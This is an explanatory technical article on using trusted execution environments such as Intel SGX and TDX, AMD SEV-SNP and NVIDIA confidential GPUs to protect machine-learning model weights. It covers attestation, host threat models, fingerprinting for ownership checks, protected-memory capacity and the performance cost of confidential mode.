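# Trusted execution environments for machine learning: what they can run and how far they protect model ownership

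## What trusted execution environments are and why model owners use them

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. It is designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading the program's data or altering its code. Most mobile phones contain one, which protects data such as the face template used to unlock the screen. Server processors from Intel and AMD now have them too, as do recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most large machine-learning models. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

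Model owners use trusted execution environments to protect a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produces and that hold most of the model's value. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) notes that owners regard a trained model as intellectual property because of the computing power, data collection and data cleaning that went into it. An owner can encrypt the weights when they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But an ordinary program cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights have to be in memory as plaintext while the model runs, and whoever runs the machine can copy them. On a rented virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others), the cloud provider can read the whole memory without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*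 (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an announcement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt the technology.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to protect a model that runs on someone else's machine. With obfuscation, the owner scrambles the program containing the model so that an attacker has trouble finding the part that checks for permission. This barely slows the model, but it has no proof of security, and an engineer with the whole program and enough time can find the check, delete it and keep the model. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, so the weights never become plaintext on the host's machine and only the owner can decrypt the result. Its security rests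 on well-studied mathematical problems, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that it slows present workloads by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, which rules out full-size language models. It also doesn't show by itself that the machine ran the right calculation. A TEE decrypts the weights only inside the protected environment and runs the model at near full speed, but the owner has to trust the hardware. Cheng and colleagues rate the security of TEEs as high provided that the manufacturer's design holds, which is a substantial assumption.

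### One program on a stranger's server

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) compares a trusted execution environment (TEE) to a lockbox. Someone loads a program Π into the box, which takes an input x and outputs Π(x), and nobody outside can see the computation. For example, a small company might want to use a stranger's server to run a model it has trained to read chest X-rays. Π would be the code that runs the model, x an X-ray and Π(x) the model's reading.

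A TEE protects a program through isolation and memory encryption. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of any program, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several virtual machines, can read the memory of every operating system running on it. Isolation means that the processor blocks both from accessing the TEE's memory. Because the TEE still shares the server's memory chips with everything else, the processor also encrypts what it writes to them. According to ANSSI, the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the running program, works on the plaintext inside the TEE, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The operating system cannot access the key, whatever its privileges. If someone dumps the server's memory to a file, the TEE's part of it is encrypted.

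None of this helps if the stranger has started the wrong program. The stranger's own software copies Π into memory, and it could instead copy in a version that writes the weights to a file. The processor therefore computes a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded, called the measurement. This is a short string that would be quite different if anyone changed a single bit of the program. The company computes the same hash from its own copy of Π, so it knows what measurement to expect.

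The measurement covers only what was in memory at launch, and ANSSI warns that a program can later add memory pages that the hash will not reflect. The usual remedy is a chain in which the measured code checks a signature on the next piece of software before starting it, and that piece does the same for the next. In October 2025 ANSSI found no cloud service offering confidential virtual machines that let a customer audit the whole chain, often because the provider supplied the first piece and did not publish it.

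Remote attestation lets the distant company learn the measurement without relying on the stranger. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, the processor's model and its firmware version, and signs it with a key that the hardware protects and the manufacturer has certified. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and then compares the measurement with its own. A genuine report shows only that some TEE produced it, so the stranger could record a report and replay it from an unprotected machine. To prevent this, Π generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in the report. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt what the company encrypts with that key, so the stranger cannot read the company's data by replaying the report.

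Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working system for private chat with a language model. The remote server uses keys that the manufacturers burned into its chips to prove that it has a genuine AMD processor and NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in confidential mode. The user's computer then checks the server's launch measurement against a hash that the researchers published.

The company cannot ship the weights inside Π, because the program arrives on the server unencrypted and the stranger can read it before launch. Instead, the company sends them as a separate encrypted file and supplies the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, a step known as key release. Many TEEs also offer sealed storage, which lets the program restart without fetching the key again. The hardware provides an encryption key bound to that one machine, and the program uses it to encrypt secrets before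 writing them to the stranger's disk. ANSSI expects cloud users to prefer fetching keys from a trusted third party after attestation, because a sealed file is useless once the work moves to another server.

Sealing also doesn't stop the disk's owner from returning last month's file, which is correctly encrypted but out of date. The guarantee that a program reads the latest value rather than an older copy is called freshness. The same problem can arise with memory. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association, places integrity, rollback and replay attacks in a grey area, with only some vendors protecting against them.

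### Four kinds of hardware

Under the Consortium's definition, a TEE must provide assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Attestation is optional, so a chip can contain a TEE that meets the definition but lacks the feature that a remote model owner needs most.

| Type | Examples | What it isolates | What a distant owner can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-class | Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the phone's main system | Nothing through TrustZone itself, which has no remote attestation |
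| Enclave | Intel SGX | The sensitive part of a single program | The measurement of that part |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine with its operating system | The measurement of what the host loaded at launch |
| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA Hopper and later | The GPU's memory and the work it does | That the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode |

A phone-class TEE does not offer attestation, so the owner needs another reason to trust what runs inside, such as the word of the phone's maker. An enclave offers attestation and keeps the amount of trusted code small, which makes it easier to review, but the developer has to split the program into trusted and untrusted parts. ANSSI notes that many developers avoid this work by using a framework that puts the whole application into the enclave, and so lose the benefit of having little code to review.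 Enclaves are also poorly suited to memory-intensive work and lack GPU support. Intel once sold SGX on consumer machines, but manufacturers now offer confidential computing only on their server ranges, which is a problem for an owner who wants to ship a model to customers' laptops.

Confidential virtual machines run existing software unmodified, and ANSSI expects most future development to go into them. But the model owner has to trust a complete operating system and usually some start-up code from the cloud provider.

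A confidential GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, which holds the driver and the serving software. Traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted. The weights sit in memory inside the GPU's own package, and *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows existing practice in treating that memory as trusted because of its location. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) dates the general release of the H100's confidential mode to June 2024 and lists the later Blackwell generation as supporting it too, with Vera Rubin to follow. Cheng and colleagues' earlier claim that TEEs could not protect models with billions of weights is therefore out of date, since it was based on such GPUs not yet being on general sale. Lee and colleagues report that Microsoft, Meta and Google are now building large services on this hardware. Meta, for example, uses it to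 summarise WhatsApp messages without seeing them.

### The malicious host

The stranger in the example is the host, the party that runs the machine. A malicious host uses its position to obtain the weights or misuse the model. It may be a cloud company, a rogue administrator inside one, an intruder with administrator rights, or a customer who has licensed the model and wants to keep using it without paying.

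Such a host controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware that boots the machine. It can modify a program before launching it, and it decides when the protected program runs and can interrupt it at any moment it chooses. It also carries all the network traffic, so it can delay, drop or repeat messages, and it keeps the disks, so it can return old files. The host can't substitute its own version of the processor's internal firmware, because the manufacturer signs it. But it can fail to install an update that fixes a known flaw, so an owner should check the firmware's version number in the attestation report.

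ANSSI distinguishes this attacker, whom it calls a malicious administrator, from a physical attacker, who has access to the hardware. The distinction makes sense for a hospital that sends patient records to a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings. Allen and colleagues observe that customers have to trust the company to do so. The distinction doesn't help a model owner who sends weights to a customer's own server, because the customer both administers the server and has physical access to it.

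### What vendors leave out

No vendor promises availability. *SEV-SNP Overview*, Singh's presentation for AMD, lists it among the things the technology does not protect, because the hypervisor still controls resources and scheduling. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's TEE-based model service, warns that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart the environment. Switching off the machine does not give the host a copy of the weights, so the lack of guaranteed availability matters to a model owner mainly when the owner needs the host's machine to respond, as in an audit.

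Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it has flaws. If Π has a flaw that lets a crafted X-ray file take control of it, the TEE will still run Π as written. ANSSI gives weak passwords and database injection as examples of faults that confidential computing doesn't address. It also notes that ordinary operating systems assume the hardware beneath them can be trusted. That assumption is false inside a confidential virtual machine, so the software needs hardening against inputs that no normal device would send.

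A TEE also cannot stop someone from copying a model through its answers. In a model stealing attack, as Mo and colleagues describe it, the attacker sends a large number of queries and trains a new model on the results. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on how many are enough. An attacker who collects N answers to random questions can, with probability at least 1 − δ, fit a copy whose mean squared error is at most ε, once

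N ≥ C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the family of models that the attacker searches and C is a constant. The proof assumes that this family includes the owner's model, and it ignores the computing time that the fitting takes. It gives no usable figure for any particular language model, then, but it does show where the defence has to lie, namely in limiting how many answers anyone receives. A program inside a TEE can keep that count, provided that the host cannot wind the counter back, which is the freshness problem again.

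Of the attacks excluded from vendors' threat models, physical attacks should trouble model owners most. ANSSI states that hardware vendors explicitly place them outside their security targets. Singh counts "offline" attacks, such as reading memory chips after a shutdown, as covered, but excludes advanced physical attacks. When researchers reported a method that requires access to the motherboard, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack lay outside its published threat model. The Confidential Computing Consortium, however, counts basic physical attacks, including eavesdropping on the link between processor and memory, as threats that the technology should address. An owner is better off relying on the vendor's document for the chip in question.

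Vendors' protections only partly cover side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or memory access patterns that let an observer infer data without reading it. Every guarantee also assumes an honest manufacturer. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the design would prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to issue valid attestations for a fake TEE.

Informed people differ on how much protection remains. The Consortium says it aims to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", a standard which allows that states and some academic laboratories may still succeed. ANSSI grants that the technology adds a useful layer of defence, but advises users not to rely on it where the provider may be hostile, because too many attacks are already known. The two positions are compatible, because weights that were expensive to train are worth great effort to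 steal, which makes the Consortium's standard hardest to meet for them.

### The ownership workflow

Since a TEE may fail, a prudent owner also prepares for the day when a copy escapes. The work then falls into four steps.

1. The owner adds fingerprints to the model. A fingerprint is a secret prompt and response that the owner trains into the weights, and each customer's copy can have its own set.
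2. The owner encrypts the weights, sends them out, and releases the key only to a TEE that passes attestation.
3. The host runs the model, wholly or partly inside the TEE.
4. If a suspicious service appears, the owner puts the secret prompts to it and sees whether the secret responses come back.

Cheng and colleagues treat fingerprints, which detect misuse, and TEEs, which prevent it, as separate constructions, though they also allow for mixtures. In their fingerprinting scheme, a host must obtain a signed permission for every query. A tester poses as an ordinary user and includes secret prompts among the queries. If the host returns the right response with no permission on record, it has broken its licence. A host that skips permission for a fraction α of its queries escapes detection in n independent tests with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Cheng and colleagues fitted 1,024 fingerprints into a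 seven-billion-weight model while keeping its accuracy high. With that many, a host that cheats on 1.4% of queries escapes detection less than once in a million.

That figure holds only if every fingerprint survives. In the experiments, somewhat more than half survived a host's ordinary further training. With 512 working fingerprints, the same host would escape detection about once in 1,400 times, so its risk of being caught would still be high. Customers who combine their differently marked copies into one model, a technique called model merging, pose a harder problem.

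The scheme also depends on keeping the fingerprints secret. A host that learns a fingerprint can filter out its prompt, and each test reveals the pair it uses, so every fingerprint works only once. Cheng and colleagues call it an important open question how to verify ownership without revealing the pairs. TEEs offer one possible answer, because an owner can use them to insert the fingerprints, guard the weights, and run the check.

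## Working out whether the model fits in protected memory

An owner who wants to run a whole model inside a TEE first has to check that it fits in protected memory, which must hold the weights and everything else the program uses while it runs. The amount available depends on the hardware. The first SGX enclaves had less than 100 MB, whereas a confidential virtual machine can now have several terabytes.

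### Adding up what the model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers usually release language models in a 16-bit format, or two bytes per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB. Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, a trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB, plus space for the scale factors that 4-bit formats also store. One 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the total to about 562 GB.

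Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. The owner still has to count all of them, because the next piece may need different ones. MiniMax-M2.7, which Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, uses about 6 billion parameters at a time, but the owner has to plan memory for all 229 billion.

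A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. The size of this attention cache, in bytes per token, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the heads are units within a layer that work in parallel. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 32 heads and 128 numbers per head needs about 0.5 MB per token in 16-bit form. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then takes 2.1 GB, and ten such conversations at once take more memory than the weights. Newer designs share keys and values between heads. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and only eight key-value heads needs about 0.33 MB per token, less than the smaller model.

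The program also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Activations take up little memory when a language model generates text, but in image models they can take up more than the weights. *Vessels* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured nine image models and found that peak memory ranged from slightly more than the size of the weights to almost six times as much. The owner of an image model should therefore measure its peak memory instead of estimating it from the file size.

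Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the program also stores a gradient for every parameter, which it uses to adjust that parameter. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also stores two running averages per parameter. With 2 bytes each for the weight and the gradient, and 4 bytes each for the two averages and a more precise copy of the weight, full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per parameter. Activations need additional memory, which grows with the amount of text in each training step. An owner who freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones avoids most of this extra memory use.

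| Model | Weights, to run it | Full fine-tuning with Adam, before activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 16-bit | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| 70 billion parameters, 16-bit | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4-bit to run | 500 GB, or about 562 GB with scale factors | 16,000 GB |

### When an enclave runs out of room

None of these models comes close to fitting in an early SGX enclave. The first SGX processors typically reserve 128 MB of the machine's memory. According to Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*, 96 MB of that goes to the enclave page cache, which holds enclaves' code and data. Kim and colleagues put the usable amount at about 93 MB, shared by all enclaves on the machine.

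Even ResNet-50, a fairly small image classifier with about 25.6 million parameters, does not fit in this space. Its weights alone take 102 MB in 32-bit form, and *CrypTFlow* (2019) reports that running it in SGX took 1,100 MB of memory before optimisation and 397 MB after.

An enclave that outgrows the page cache keeps running by paging. The processor encrypts a page (a 4 KB block of memory), and the operating system moves it to ordinary memory. When the program needs the page again, the operating system brings it back, and the processor decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. Kim and colleagues report that each swap can take hundreds of thousands of processor cycles, partly because the program has to leave the enclave and re-enter it. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) warn in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* that paging also creates a side channel,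 because the host can see which pages the program needs and when.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the nine image models ran about seven times slower on average inside SGX. VGG16 took 118 seconds to classify an image inside SGX, compared with 7 seconds outside it. The model used fewer than 300,000 pages of memory at its peak, but the machine made 3.76 million swaps for a single prediction, moving each page in and out about 13 times on average.

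Paging accounted for only a little over a quarter of the total running time, so it was not the only cause. AlexNet had the worst slowdown, at 21 times, despite far fewer swaps than VGG16. Most of the weights in both models are in fully connected layers, where every input feeds every output. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (2021) identifies decrypting these layers' large weight matrices as a separate bottleneck, which probably explains part of the result.

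*Privado* (2018) found that SGX added no slowdown for models that used less than 90 MB of memory. SqueezeNet's weights take only about 5 MB, but the model exceeded that limit when it processed three images at once, because each extra image required memory for its own activations.

### Squeezing a model into 100 MB

Kim and colleagues traced much of the problem to wasteful software. Deep learning programs reserved memory for every layer at the start and kept it all until the prediction was finished, even though they needed each layer's weights only while that layer ran. A network's structure fixes the size of each layer, so memory use can be planned before the program starts.

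Vessels, a system by Kim and colleagues, works out which data must be in memory at the same time and makes successive layers reuse one small pool. It loads each layer's weights just before the layer runs, and it divides any layer that is too large for the pool. When several requests arrive together, it delays those that would overfill the shared page cache. Vessels reduced protected memory use by 73% to 91% and improved the time per prediction by 18% to 94%, with no loss of accuracy. Earlier systems had relied on quantisation, which reduced accuracy by 2% to 3%. The better of the two earlier systems that Kim and colleagues tested still ran the InceptionV3 image model three times slower than an unprotected machine.

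*InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) also shrinks the software. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis point out that the standard frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, take up 1.3 GB and 760 MB, so neither would fit in an early enclave even without a model. Their replacement engine takes up 46 MB, or 59 MB with its supporting libraries, which leaves about 41 MB for the model.

InferONNX cuts a model into pieces, each a group of consecutive operations that fits in the remaining protected memory. It stores the pieces encrypted on disk, then loads and runs them one after another. The number of pieces depends on how much memory individual operations use, so file size is a poor guide to it. DenseNet121, at 31 MB, needed 31 pieces, while ResNet101 V2, at 170 MB, needed 25. An operation too large for the enclave by itself still causes paging, because InferONNX cannot divide it.

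The largest model that Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis tested, the 451 MB EfficientNet V2, ran 3.65 times slower inside SGX than outside when they left it whole. Dividing the larger models into pieces made them between 2.6 and 4 times faster than loading the whole encrypted model from disk for every request. But loading from disk took roughly four to six times as long as keeping the whole model in memory, so even the divided models remained slower than unprotected ones.

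The method would not make a language model practical to run. A 7-billion-parameter model would have to be split into about 340 pieces of 41 MB each, and the machine would have to reload every piece for each token it produced.

### Why Intel made the region small, and what it gave up to enlarge it

Early SGX had little protected memory because of how it guaranteed freshness. *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)* (Gueron, 2016) describes the design. The processor reads and writes memory in 64-byte lines. For each protected line, the encryption engine keeps a counter that increases with every write. It also keeps a tag, a short code that it computes with a secret key from the data, the address and the counter. If the host changes the line, the tag no longer matches.

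A host could try to get round this by saving an old line with its old counter and tag, and later putting all three back. The three would match, so the engine has to protect the counters too. The host cannot reach counters kept on the chip, but storage there is very expensive, so the engine packs eight counters into one line and gives that line its own tag and counter. It groups those higher counters in eights too, and repeats this until the top level is small enough to keep on the chip. To pass off an old line as current, the host would have to restore the old value of every counter above it, including one on the chip that it cannot change.

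In Gueron's worked example, 96 MB of data needs 24 MB of tags and counters. The next three levels take 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB, and the last 3 KB is stored on the chip. The total is about 122 MB, nearly all of the 128 MB that early SGX reserved. Each memory access can also require the engine to fetch a line from several levels of the tree, although it keeps recently used counters in a cache. Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5% on a benchmark program that plays Go.

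This was tolerable while programs put only a password store or a signing key in an enclave, but cloud customers began to put whole applications inside. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain why Intel, their employer, did not just extend the tree. Adding storage on the chip would increase the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree would multiply the protected memory by eight, but it would use more memory bandwidth, and the tree would also need more storage as it grew. At Gueron's proportions, protecting 512 GB of data would take about 137 GB of tags and counters, plus either 16 MB of storage on the chip or four more levels to fetch.

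Intel dropped the tree and switched to AES-XTS encryption, which mixes the data's address into the calculation but uses no counter, so it needs no extra memory and adds only a small delay to each access. Because AES-XTS is deterministic, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this method keeps data fully confidential only from a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once. An attacker who watches the memory over time can build a dictionary of repeated values.

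The tree had also stopped some software attacks, such as mapping an ordinary address to an enclave's memory. Johnson and colleagues describe replacements with less overhead. The processor uses a spare bit in the error-correcting memory to mark each line that an enclave has written. If outside software reads a marked line, it receives a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that outside software has overwritten, the system disables SGX. Trusted firmware also checks at start-up that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location.

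In Johnson and colleagues' comparison, the new design still protects against replay and tampering by software, but no longer by someone with access to the hardware. Intel's 2025 paper describes an optional mode, for both SGX and TDX, that adds a tag to each line. This can expose some physical tampering, but not replay, because an old line still matches its old tag. Intel's support page on enclave memory, however, describes the enlarged region as "integrity-protected" without qualification, which is true only against software unless the optional mode is on.

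Replaying an old copy of the weights has no effect, because they do not change while a model runs, but replay could restore old values of the program's other data, including any count of how many queries a customer has made. Johnson and colleagues also note that a host able to replay arbitrary memory could inject code into an enclave. Such code could read the weights. The larger capacity therefore reduces protection for an owner whose customer has the machine on the premises.

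*SecScale (2024)* lists early SGX as the only major commercial TEE to provide freshness in hardware along with the other three guarantees it considers. Intel withdrew SGX from consumer machines, starting with its 11th and 12th generation processors.

### What current hardware can hold

Intel's support page, last reviewed in June 2026, lists a maximum of 256 MB of protected memory for server processors before the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips. From that generation on, the maximum is 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB in a machine with two. Some chips have much less, so an owner would need to look up the exact processor. Fifth-generation processors, for example, come with 512, 128 or 64 GB depending on the model. The machine's firmware settings also affect the amount.

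Intel explains that the SGX2 instructions let an enclave claim memory while it is running but do not raise the memory limit. The name SGX2 is therefore not a reliable guide to capacity, although people often associate it with the larger enclaves.

Confidential virtual machines have no separate enclave region to fill. Lee and colleagues note that they can support several terabytes of memory, so the practical limit is the largest machine the cloud provider rents out. Several terabytes is enough for the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits and for full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter one. Even when they fit in memory, though, large language models run far faster on GPUs.

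NVIDIA's B200 GPU has about 183 GB of usable memory. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserves 700 MB regardless of workload. It is safest to subtract this when calculating the memory left for the attention cache. Loading the 7-billion-parameter model leaves about 168 GB, enough to cache roughly 320,000 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model leaves about 42 GB, enough for roughly 130,000 tokens across all users. A server that handles many long conversations would need a second GPU or a quantised model.

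Larger models can be split across several GPUs, though encrypting the traffic between them slows the models somewhat. Three B200s could hold the trillion-parameter model's 500 GB of weights, but adding the scale factors brings the number needed to four. Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on eight B200s in confidential mode, and trained a 41-billion-parameter model on the same machine. At 16 bytes per parameter, that training run would need about 656 GB before activations, less than half of what the eight GPUs hold.

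The following table compares these capacities with the memory that the three example models need. The figures include only the weights for running a model and 16 bytes per parameter for fine-tuning it, so the attention cache and activations have to fit in the remaining memory.

| Hardware | Protected memory | Largest example it can run | Largest example it can fully fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | 128 MB, of which about 93 MB is usable | None | None |
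| Later SGX, smallest fifth-generation option | 64 GB | 7 billion | None |
| Later SGX, one processor | Up to 512 GB | 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Later SGX, two processors | Up to 1 TB | 1 trillion at 4 bits | 7 billion |
| Confidential virtual machine | Several terabytes, depending on the provider | 1 trillion at 4 bits | 70 billion |
| One B200 GPU | About 183 GB | 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Eight B200 GPUs | About 1,460 GB | 1 trillion at 4 bits | 70 billion |

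Fully fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model would take at least 88 B200s, or eleven machines of eight.

### Devices that are still short of memory

Some papers still describe TEEs in general as too small for large models, although that is no longer true of current servers. *Seculator (2022)* already observed that memory-saving methods such as Vessels lose their purpose when an enclave can have 512 GB. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis present limited memory as a general problem of TEEs, but they tested InferONNX on a Core i7-7700, a 2017 desktop processor with first-generation SGX.

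They stayed with the older design because the newer one gives only partial protection against physical attacks. An owner who sends a small model to a customer's computer might make the same choice, though it means depending on ageing machines.

Xeon servers from before the third Scalable generation are also still limited to 256 MB or less, and some later chips for small servers offer little more. In the Intel support forum thread *SGX Enclave (ECP) Size for W-1270TE*, the user Iwasakey quotes Intel's specification for one of these chips, the Xeon E-2386G, as 0.5 GB. That would hold ResNet-50 comfortably but no language model of the sizes considered here.

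On phones, TrustZone has no fixed maximum in hardware, but Duy and colleagues explain that the device divides its memory between the secure world and the main system when it starts, and cannot change the division afterwards. Ordinary apps cannot use the secure world's share, so manufacturers tend to keep it small. The model owner has to get the size of that share from the manufacturer of each device. If the model is too large even after quantisation, the owner can either load it in pieces, as InferONNX does, or keep only part of it inside the TEE.

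## Estimating how much protection slows the model down

A model that fits in protected memory may still run too slowly to be worth protecting. On current NVIDIA GPUs, a well-configured server usually loses 1% to 8% of its speed in confidential mode, but the same hardware with default software settings can lose 30% to 40%. An owner who knows what causes the slowdown can avoid most of that larger loss.

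### Where the time goes

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) timed large matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 GPU and found that they kept 99.8% of their normal speed. The GPU blocks outside access to its memory instead of encrypting it, so calculations don't wait for decryption. The delays arise when data or commands enter or leave the GPU.

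The first source of delay is copying between the processor and the GPU. Normally the GPU reads the processor's memory directly, but it cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. The processor has to encrypt the data and put it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, large copies ran at about 10 GB/s, compared with about 52 GB/s without protection, and adding processor threads did not help. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s on a B300 by opening many separate sessions with the same GPU.

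The second source of slowdown is the commands the processor sends to the GPU to launch kernels, small programs that each perform one operation. A language model may need hundreds of launches per token. Confidential mode encrypts each command, which raised the time per launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds on Asad and Grunseid's machine. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that most of the extra time was spent preparing for the encryption and little on the encryption itself.

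The third is traffic between GPUs that share a model, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth fell by about 10% for typical exchanges and that the delay for a very short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Encryption may not be the main reason for the longer delay, because Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay on the older Hopper GPUs, which leave NVLink traffic unencrypted in confidential mode.

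### The benchmark on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Their study measures only speed and assumes that the protection works.

The design is careful, however. The researchers ran each workload twice on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, model files and GPUs, and changed only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and whether Intel TDX protected the virtual machine. They restarted the machine before each run because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a slow state. One run without a restart had shown a 16% performance loss on a workload that really loses 2%.

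They conclude that serving loses 1% to 3% of throughput when well configured and 30% to 40% in avoidable configurations, and that training on eight GPUs takes 10% to 13% longer. Individual results vary more than these ranges suggest.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% of throughput |
| One GPU, software as shipped | 34% to 39% of throughput |
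| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 2.8% to 3.6% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14.4% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit | 11% to 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit | 24% more time per step |

The two results for MiniMax-M2.7 with long answers are the most reliable, because Asad and Grunseid repeated those runs five times in each mode. Most of the other serving results come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still delivered 94% of the throughput, so an owner should use no more GPUs than the model needs.

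Protection slows the model down more when answers are short, because the GPUs exchange much more data while reading the prompt than while writing each token. A long answer spreads the delay from reading the prompt over more tokens.

The way the GPUs divide the model also matters. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs have to combine their results at each layer. When MiniMax-M2.7 was divided partly in this way and gave 256-token answers, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. In a 397-billion-parameter model that used no tensor parallelism, the loss instead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to how the models were divided, but the tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs.

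The 34% to 39% loss arises at the end of each step, when the serving program (the software that handles users' requests) copies the new token from the GPU to the processor. The program normally prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode it has to wait until the copy finishes, and the GPU sits idle. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%, and it used less power.

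The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread so that the main program can carry on. With this change and some related patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU ran within 0.6% of its unprotected speed at every load tested. When Asad and Grunseid varied the lengths of prompts and answers, the largest slowdown was 6.5%.

Their headline range for training leaves out the 8-bit result, but this matters little because 8-bit training on this machine was slower than 16-bit even without protection. Verma and Drean, who work for the vendor Tinfoil, found larger losses with different training software. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B300s lost 21% of its throughput, and training only a small set of added weights lost 30%. The second method does less computing in each step but still needs much of the same coordination, so fixed delays take up a larger share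 of the time. A loss of 10% to 30% is a reasonable assumption until an owner has tested the actual training job, whether ordinary fine-tuning or fingerprint training.

### Estimating the time to load the weights

The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section has 140 GB of weights. At 10 GB/s, copying them to a confidential GPU takes 14 seconds, compared with less than 3 seconds at the unprotected rate. Asad and Grunseid also give a rate of 3.5 GB/s elsewhere in their paper, without explaining the difference. At that rate, the copy would take 40 seconds.

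The type of memory may account for some of the difference. Programmers usually speed up copies by "pinning" data, or locking it in place so that the GPU can fetch it directly. In confidential mode, however, Verma and Drean found that copies from pinned memory were slower, at 4 to 11 GB/s compared with 15 GB/s from ordinary memory.

Poor loading software can delay a model far more than encryption does. Yin and Wang loaded a model with about 63 GB of weights onto a B300 in confidential mode. The default loader took 287 seconds, while one that copied through several sessions at once took 8.4 seconds. At those rates, the 140 GB model would take about ten and a half minutes with the default loader and 19 seconds with the faster one. They timed the loaders only in confidential mode, so some of the 287 seconds is probably due to the loader being slow even without protection.

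A server loads the model once each time it starts, so a long load matters little if the server runs for weeks. It matters much more if the owner starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

### Estimating the time to produce a token

For a model on one GPU, the main extra cost of each decoding step (the work of producing the next token for every current user) is roughly

extra time per step = kernel launches per step × extra time per launch

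Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown with a small program that imitates a 36-layer language model serving eight users. Each step needed 181 launches and took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, about 2.4 times as long.

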